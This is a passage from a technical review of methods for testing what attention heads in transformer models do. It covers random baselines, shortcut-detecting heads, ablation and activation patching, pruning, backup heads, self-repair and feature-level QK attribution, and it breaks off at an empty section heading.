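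The random network must also be a fair comparison. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers' training adds anything to them. Gemma's attention does not divide the logits by the usual $\sqrt{d_h}$, so a randomly initialised copy could fail for reasons unrelated to training. Bektursun therefore added a second random network with the usual divisor. In a simulated robot task, a layer of trained Gemma succeeded 60% of the time on average, while both random networks stayed at or below about 1%.

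*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating random networks as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can still fit a trained network equally well. Suppose two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first component predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only the second.

### Scores that add nothing to simpler measurements

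A score can also beat random networks and still be no more useful than a much simpler measurement. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports this for two models of gene activity, scGPT (96 heads) and Geneformer V2-316M (324 heads). Such models treat the genes in a cell as tokens, and biologists often read their attention as a map of which genes regulate which others.

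The main data came from an experiment that turned down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 cells of the human cell line K562. For each gene turned down, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention between that gene and each of them, averaged across the heads of layer 13 and across 2,000 untreated cells. In a good ranking, the genes whose activity changed would come first. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 beforehand, using brain tissue data.

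One alternative was the correlation between two genes' activity. The other three were features of the possible target gene alone: its average activity, its variance, and how often the measurement misses it.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 |
| Each gene-level feature alone | 0.81–0.88 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 |
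| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 |
| Change from adding correlation to these | −0.002 |

The last three rows use 559,720 pairs, each made up of a perturbed gene and a possible target, which is enough to almost certainly detect a change of 0.005. Other statistical models and stricter splits between training and test data also showed no substantial benefit.

The gene-level features don't depend on which gene the experiment turned down. They predict well because changes are easier to detect in active, variable genes, and attention partly reflects the same properties. When Kendiukhov compared each affected gene with five unaffected genes that had similar features, attention's AUC was only 0.609, and adding attention to the features still didn't improve the predictions.

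In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, the gene-level features reached an AUC of 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention in layer 15 had an AUC of 0.748 and correlation had 0.658. Comparing only these two would have been misleading, because the difference could be mistaken for evidence that attention captures regulation.

Kendiukhov simulated cells in which 20 genes regulated known targets, to check that the method could detect a real link between genes. Adding pairwise scores to the gene-level features raised the AUC by between 0.45 and 0.52. This shows that the procedure can detect such links, but the test was easy because Kendiukhov had made each gene's variance uninformative. The real task requires detecting a small extra signal on top of features that already predict well.

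Attention in these models does contain some information about regulation. In Geneformer's layer 15, it identified regulatory pairs from TRRUST, a database of experimentally supported links, with an AUC of 0.75. Turning down a gene may not detectably change the genes it regulates, for instance because the cell compensates. The negative result on predicting perturbation effects therefore does not show that attention is unrelated to regulation.

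Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's heads by how well each recovered the TRRUST links, then set the highest-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | AUC for perturbation targets |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

The drop was significant for random heads but not for any of the top-ranked heads tested. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread redundantly across the network.

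The order of the layers may offer a simpler explanation. The AUC here measures a ranking based on attention weights, and its value with no heads removed matches the one for layer 13. If the weights came from layer 13 throughout, removing heads in later layers could not have changed them. Layers that recover regulation well tend to be late, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the AUC, while random heads come from all layers. Removing all of layer 14 left the AUC unchanged. However, removing top-ranked heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the top-ranked heads are unnecessary.

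The scGPT results don't follow this pattern. Zeroing the 20 top-ranked heads lowered the AUC for known regulation by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Zeroing random sets of 20 heads lowered it on average by 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 in the same tissues. Ablation clearly had an effect, but the differences between top-ranked and random heads were within the variation between random sets.

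The same test for added value works on text. If a head seems to detect names, an auditor could first use capital letters, position and word frequency to predict which words are names. If adding the head's attention doesn't improve those predictions on new text, the score is no evidence that the head detects anything more than these features.

### Heads that attend to a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. For example, hospitals often stamp text on the corner of an X-ray, so a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for heads that attend to this text in ViT-Base/16, a 144-head image model trained on ordinary photographs, not X-rays.

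The model divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and uses an extra summary token to collect information for classification. Muhumuza and Kalenzi calculated four metrics for each head from this token's attention to the patches, and one head, the tenth in layer 8, stood out.

| Metric | What it measures | Value for this head |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly attention is spread (5.28 if perfectly even) | 2.88 |
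| Mean attention distance | Weighted average distance between attended patches | 6.18 |
| Maximum single-patch attention | Largest weight on any one patch | 0.346, against 0.124 for the next head |
| Corner-to-lung ratio | Average weight in the top-left 3 × 3 patches, divided by the average in the central 6 × 6 | Varies by image |

The ratio was above 2 in 123 of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, and these images were labelled spurious. The ratio averaged 57.5 in these images and 0.77 in the other 77. The reported difference between the two groups is highly significant, but this is partly circular because the ratio defined the groups. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 2 and 10 would not change which images fell in each group, which is more informative.

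The ratio of 57.5 also overstates how strongly the head attends to the corner. In the spurious images, the average weight on a corner patch was 0.0164, so the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the attention. The ratio is large mainly because the centre received almost none. The central square also only approximates the lung area, and in a typical chest X-ray it includes much of the heart and spine.

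To test whether the text in the corner attracted the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered it with a plain grey square. This failed because the square itself attracted attention. They then filled in the corner with texture from the surrounding image, and the head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the centre rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the spurious images and hardly changed in the others. The result with texture is good evidence that something in the corner influences where the head attends.

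No intervention confirmed that the head drives predictions. In a version of the model trained to diagnose chest conditions, removing the head changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of spurious images and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Removing it along with two other heads changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively (p = 0.532). In a second classifier, removing the head changed only 0.5% of all diagnoses.

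Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, so tests of the model's output can't detect the shortcut. The results fit equally well with a model that doesn't use the text in the corner. They have evidence that the head attends to the corner, but none that its attention affects the diagnosis. The test with three heads cannot settle this, because they chose the other two for their low entropy, without evidence that either attends to the corner. Filling in the corner and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test, and it would work however many heads attend to the text.

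They found similar attention patterns in a second X-ray collection and in two other image models. After they trained all layers of the original model on X-rays, the number of spurious images rose from 123 to 125. They suggest that this training may reinforce the shortcut, but an increase of two images is weak evidence, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head attended to corners before the model had seen any X-rays, so it may simply respond to isolated, high-contrast details.

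Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, instead searched for shortcut heads using their contributions to predictions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tends to mistake a waterbird photographed on land for a landbird because it relies partly on the background. Yeo and colleagues compared each head's contribution on images with mismatched backgrounds that CLIP got wrong with its contribution on those CLIP got right. They replaced the output of the suspected background heads with an average, and strengthened features of the correct class in other heads. Accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by more than 50% compared with other methods that don't retrain the model. The gain comes from both changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the background heads alone.

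If removing a background head changes CLIP's answers, then "this head makes the model rely on the background" is a faithful explanation, even though the background is a poor guide to the species. In the single-cell models, attention partly matches real gene regulation, but there is no good evidence that the predictions depend on it. For the X-ray head, an auditor could test whether the explanation is faithful by filling in the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Separately, the auditor could test whether the text is a sound basis for diagnosis by using X-rays from hospitals that label their images differently.

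## Testing a head by ablation and activation patching

To test whether a model uses a particular head, an auditor has to change that head and check how the model's output changes, just as painting over the text on an X-ray tests whether the model uses the text. Ablation removes the head's contribution, while activation patching replaces it with one recorded on another input.

These tests can distinguish between heads that look alike. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer focus their attention about equally sharply, but ablation has a large effect for only one of them.

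### What replaces the head output

To ablate a head, the auditor runs the model on a text, overwrites the head's output $z_i$, and recomputes the later layers. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, *mean ablation* with the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and *resample ablation* with the head's output on another text, usually a random one.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting the head output into its average and the rest:

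$$z_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the average and $\delta_i(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$. The average does not depend on the particular text, but later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests this as a reason zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, and uses mean ablation instead.

The reference set determines what mean ablation removes. That study tested indirect-object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". An average over many such sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice, which helps the model find the answer. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different names.

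The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. But *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

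Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. Suppose a component has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 substitutes the partner's activation. If the original activation $a$ is 3 and the partner's activation $a'$ is 1, zero ablation has a dose of −2 and moves the activation twice as far past the midpoint as swapping in the partner's would. If the average activation over the reference set is 2.5, mean ablation has a dose of 0.5 and removes half of the difference. Ahmad and colleagues define doses for single neurons and directions. A whole head output has no single dose,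 but ablating it can fall short or overshoot in the same way.

The replacement also has to happen before the output matrix, because afterwards the heads' contributions are mixed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two placements on a copying task. The effects measured after the output matrix had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured before it, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

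### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt that differs in a key fact. One version, which *HydraHead* (2026) uses to test necessity, puts the head's corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much the answer suffers. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) works in the opposite direction, putting the clean activation into the corrupted run. The usual measure is then the fraction of the lost logit difference that comes back:

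$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. If $LD$ is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

Corrupting a head in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give opposite results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the answer back completely. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys the answer, while restoring only one has no effect. An auditor who runs only one of these tests will miss the heads in one of the two cases.

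Both versions include the effects of everything later layers do with the head's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced *path patching*, which replaces the output only along chosen routes, such as the route from the head to the final logits that bypasses all other heads. It can therefore distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that helps a later head write it.

Patching needs controls too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) takes activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but has entirely different random tokens. If the patch still works, the activations must carry information more general than the tokens. The paper also patches the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions.

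### Heads, outcomes and comparisons

Ablating heads one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Ablating heads in groups can find these, but removing a large group may damage the model whatever those heads do. For example, removing 32 of the heads least related to protein contacts disrupted folding. For small groups, an auditor can test every combination, as Quirke did for sets of five heads, which have 31 non-empty subsets.

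The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on the outcome measure. If an ablation reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 3.5 logits to 0.5, the model still answers "Mary" and its accuracy doesn't change. Logit differences and log-probabilities show the drop, but they can also make an effect look more specific than it is. Removing five heads from a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.364 nats, and that of correct answers to other tasks by at most 0.051. But when Quirke counted exact answers, using a larger set of 120 arithmetic problems, ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on the other tasks.

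As in steering tests, random control heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matched them in this way for heads with sharply peaked attention, which are more common in late layers. The auditor can also test other tasks. Quirke's selectivity score for a head $h$ subtracts the worst damage on any other task from the damage on the target task:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

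*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* shows that ablation can pass strict tests. The paper chose five heads using one part of the data, ablated them on another part, and compared the effect with that of ablating 1,000 matched random sets of heads. The effect of the chosen heads was significant (p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 sets allow).

### What pruning studies found in 2019

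The first systematic ablations of attention heads measured how many heads a model could lose. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model and a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set one head's output to zero at a time, without retraining. In the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, only eight of the 96 heads significantly changed the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) when removed. Four of those eight removals improved the score. The largest drop was 0.53, from a score of 36.05.

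They also removed all but one head in a layer. This had little effect in most layers, but the translation model's score fell by 13.56 when they did it in the last layer that attends to the source sentence.

To remove heads from the whole network, Michel and colleagues needed a quick way to rank them. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, normally equal to 1, and measured how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it:

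$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|z^h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial z^h}\right|$$

Ablating a head changes its mask from 1 to 0. If the loss changed linearly between these values, the gradient with respect to the mask would give the exact size of the effect. One forward and one backward pass per text are enough to score every head this way. The score is less accurate when the change is nonlinear, and because it uses the gradient's absolute value, it doesn't show whether a head helps or harms.

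When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable drop in performance. Removing more heads caused a sharp drop. On some other datasets, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share of heads but let the model adapt. They added a learned gate to each of the 48 heads that read the source sentence in an English-to-Russian model, then continued training with a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

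The heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object. With 17 heads left, the model still had every function Voita and colleagues identified. As pruning continued, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Because the remaining heads changed during pruning, the result does not mean that 38 heads were unused in the original model.

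Later summaries sometimes misreport these results. In their review, Kadem and Zheng write that Michel and colleagues could remove 70–90% of BERT's heads. They also list heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, although these were among the last heads removed.

### Importance depends on the data and the training

In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) applied Michel and colleagues' score to tabular data. They trained a 48-head transformer separately on each of 40 datasets, then removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads. They compared removing the lowest-scoring heads first, removing the highest-scoring heads first, and removing heads in random order.

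This gives 160 comparisons, four per dataset. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of them, or 72.5%. Random removal was best in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first was best in 11. The paper's text gives 29 for random removal, or 18%, which leaves out four cases with a second training method. If the scores contained no information, each order would be best about a third of the time, so the scores are useful but far from reliable on an individual dataset.

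The second training method scales each head's output by its current importance relative to the rest of its layer. Its effect varied between datasets. On a handwritten digit dataset, it made the model more robust to losing heads. On an eye movement dataset, it lowered performance before any heads were removed. It also lowered the starting performance on a small dataset about eucalyptus trees, but the model stayed at that level after losing 60% of its heads. The ordinary model's performance began to decline after it lost 15 heads.

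The important heads were in different places in different models, with no consistent pattern across layers. In a model trained on software data, the most important head was in the layer whose other heads were the least important. It's hard to say how much of this variation comes from the data, because two of the three maps that JadAllah and colleagues show come from models trained with scaling and the third from a model trained without it. Random starting weights may also contribute. Whatever the cause, a list of important heads doesn't carry over from one trained model to another, as the protein-folding checkpoints also showed.

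A head's importance is more stable when the model stays the same. Michel and colleagues tested each of their models on a second dataset for the same task, and the effects of removing individual heads on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5.

### Backup heads

A head can contribute a lot to a model's output and still have a small ablation effect. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three heads in GPT-2 Small, the *name movers*, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and write it to the output. They copy other names too. When the researchers fed names directly through each head's OV circuit, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

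Removing all three name movers should therefore have sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John", but the lead fell by only 5% because other heads began to write the name instead. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct effects *backup name movers*. Only four closely resembled name movers before the ablation. One of the others seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the 2.57-logit lead by 0.28 logits. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

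Their method finds backups by measuring each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads $S$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, given that } S \text{ is gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. An irrelevant head has little effect either time, a head with an independent job has about the same effect both times, and a backup has a larger effect the second time. This score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94. Ordinary single-head ablation had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the method was not just detecting that the model was impaired. The method's main limitation is that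 the auditor must already know which heads to remove first.

The direction of patching also affects whether backups show up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads on this task using both corrupted and clean prompts. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th on corrupted prompts, where the other heads had no answer to supply, but between 15th and 128th on clean prompts. Even one of the name movers fell from 1st on corrupted prompts to 12th on clean ones.

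### Compensation without backups

Removing a head can also trigger compensation when no other head takes over its work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

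If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

**Layer normalisation.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains grows:

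$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head lowers the scale by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output in response.

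Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation scale fell on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last attention layer, sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been increasing it. Across several models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because self-repair varies greatly from token to token. They advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

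Rescaling usually has a smaller effect on the difference between two answers' logits, because it multiplies all the logits. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits, the same 2% adds only 0.06 to the lead. This may partly explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured a difference between true and false answers, found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

A later component may partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way.

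Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair more generally. They varied the dose to one or two important neurons in four models and recorded the contribution of later components to the answer. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution $E$ followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the component supports the answer more as the original signal weakens. $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the 68 components. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its support would instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses well.

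In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative slope. Gong and colleagues' method can't distinguish a dormant backup from a counterweight because it compares only two states of the model, and both explanations predict that a component will matter more once the name movers are removed.

Several kinds of compensation can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 of this by increasing their support. The rest came from rescaling and from weaker suppression by heads that normally oppose copying. These effects add to the redistribution of weight inside softmax described earlier.

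### A ladder of evidence

A large ablation effect has a different problem, which is that it does not reveal what the head contributes. Quirke's stress test, from June 2026, separates four kinds of evidence:

1. *Necessity.* Removing the head damages the target task more than other tasks.
2. *Decodability.* A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
3. *Same-prompt repair.* After ablation, putting back the head's own activation from the same prompt repairs the damage.
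4. *Cross-prompt transfer.* Moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

Quirke applied these tests to three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Each task had 25 prompts. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the search found five heads whose removal selectively damaged performance on the target task. Classifiers identified the task from the selected heads' activations with 76% to 93% accuracy.

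On the clock-time task in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats, which divides it by about 1.6. Quirke then ablated only the leading head, which is in the first layer, and restored its activations at either the prompt's positions or the answer's. Restoring them at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's positions, so the head matters while the model processes the prompt. One possible interpretation is that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

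To test this, Quirke copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. On its own, this looks like a successful transfer of "add".

The control copied the activation between two prompts that require the same operation but differ in other ways. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338 nats, even though there was no change of operation to transfer. If the head carried the operation, the test patch should have had a clearly larger effect than the control patch. Its effect was slightly smaller, so whatever caused the rise in the control is enough to explain the rise in the test. Implausible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, which suggests that the patch carried general information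 about the source prompt.

The role claim fails because there is no additional effect when the operation changes. This argument holds even if the control's effect isn't truly larger. The difference of 0.129 nats could be noise, since these are point estimates without confidence intervals.

In other cases the patch did almost nothing. The table lists four heads whose restoration at the prompt's positions repaired nearly all the damage. (L8H11 is head 11 in layer 8, counting from zero.)

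| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a state that does transfer. Quirke included two positive controls. In the first, adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify the task. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite.

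The second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. Only one of three training runs produced a compact internal state that specified the operation. In that run, changing the state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the most effective random change of the same size.

Neither control matches the main experiment, which patched attention heads in large models whose prompts already specified another operation. The failures could therefore mean either that these heads don't carry the operation or that the patch was too weak to override the prompt. The evidence against the role claim is strongest for clock times, where the patch clearly affected the output but the matched control affected it just as much.

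This distinction also helps reconcile Quirke's findings with the earlier results on function-vector heads. Patching those heads supplied information that the shuffled examples lacked, and did not have to override an instruction.

Another limitation is that Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls in only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation task. The study does not rule out a transferable state in feed-forward layers, in larger groups of heads or in other models.

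### Which rung a claim needs

| Claim | Evidence required | Control that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs this head for the task | Necessity | Random heads from the same layers, and other tasks |
| The head's activation contains information about X | Decodability | A classifier that sees only simpler features of the text |
| The head matters while the model reads the question | Same-prompt repair | Restoring the activation at the answer's positions instead |
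| The head tells the model which operation to perform | Cross-prompt transfer, as well as the other three | A patch between prompts that ask for the same operation |
| The head is idle on this task | A negligible effect even when other heads are missing | Removing the head together with its likely backups |

A head doesn't have to pass these tests in order. One with a good backup could fail the necessity test and still carry a state that transfers. Showing that the head *can* specify an operation therefore requires only the transfer test. Showing that the model *relies* on the head to do so also requires evidence of necessity, if possible with the backup removed.

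## Testing whether a description covers everything a head does

Researchers usually write the prompts for ablation and patching tests with one task in mind. A head may do X whenever it is needed on these prompts, but X could still be a small share of the head's activity on ordinary text, where the task may be rare. To measure that share, an auditor has to start with text that wasn't selected for the task and check what the head is doing whenever it is active.

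Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to help test whether a description covers everything a head does. It shows a head's attention on samples from a broad dataset, grouped by how strongly the head attends. They used it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, with very different results.

### Induction on sounds and meanings

HeadVis computes the induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens, but the score still counts only exact repeats. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This attention adds nothing to the score because "gleam" had not appeared before. But the two words rhyme, and attending to the token after a rhyming word is induction with a looser test for a match. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, items in the same place in two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

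One rhyme in one poem is weak evidence that a head matches sounds. *QK attribution* gives better evidence by splitting the attention logit into contributions from pairs of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and strength $\alpha_{if}$ at position $i$, then

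$$x_i = \sum_f \alpha_{if}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder misses. Substituting this into the formula for the attention logit gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f,g} \alpha_{if}\,\alpha_{jg}\; d_f W_{QK}\, d_g^\top \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. In an invented example for "gleam" and the line break, the interaction is $d_f W_{QK}\, d_g^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$.

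| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | Interaction | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound at end of line (3) | line break after "ee" sound (2) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "ee" sound at end of line (3) | line break (4) | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| noun (1) | line break after "ee" sound (2) | 0 | 0 |
| noun (1) | line break (4) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Constant and error terms | | | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **3.5** |

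In the real head, the top pair also linked a feature for the sound at the end of a line to a feature for a line break after that sound. A similar breakdown of the OV circuit showed that only the matching is loose, since the copying is ordinary: the head reads a line break and promotes a line break.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's main limits. The method explains the attention logit for one key, but the attention weight also depends on the logits of competing keys. An auditor can inspect those logits too, but has no automatic way to find the ones that matter. The error terms may also hide part of the explanation.

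Feature pairs only describe the logit, so Kamath and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attributions suggested that the relevant heads attend partly based on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Removing that feature from these heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead. This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

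### Three jobs or one

The second head, mentioned earlier, measures line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of split words and of split years, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours cover most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

Luger and colleagues then checked whether the three behaviours also differ in the head's internal vectors. They collected its queries, keys and outputs for strongly attended pairs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in each of the three sets of vectors. They treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as proof, because the directions with the most variation need not affect attention. They propose a more direct test, which is to split the head into three smaller heads,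 one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original's output. Nobody has yet run this test on this head.

Even the description of a single behaviour was slightly wrong. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and both the attention patterns and the QK attributions suggested that the head handles them all. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A description based on examples can miss such a boundary unless someone tests the whole range.

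Another head seemed to pick the answer to multiple-choice questions. Its strongest examples on ordinary text included dialogues and other passages in which the model was about to repeat something from earlier, but no multiple-choice questions. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud without clusters. Its OV circuit always copied, and its QK circuit matched a position about to produce some content with a position the model had marked as relevant.

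The features involved were different in each setting, so this could still have been many behaviours with a common form. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream. The same analysis of the line-width head's behaviour on years found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad behaviour, but this claim is hard to refute because they don't have a description precise enough to check against every example.

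Kamath and colleagues found similarly broad heads that check whether two things fit together. Some attend more strongly when a statement is right, and others when it is wrong. The same heads responded to questions about whether a banana is yellow and whether 18 + 5 = 23, so someone who had seen only the banana question might have called them colour heads. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer about the banana from "Yes" to "No".

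### A clear mechanism on unclear data

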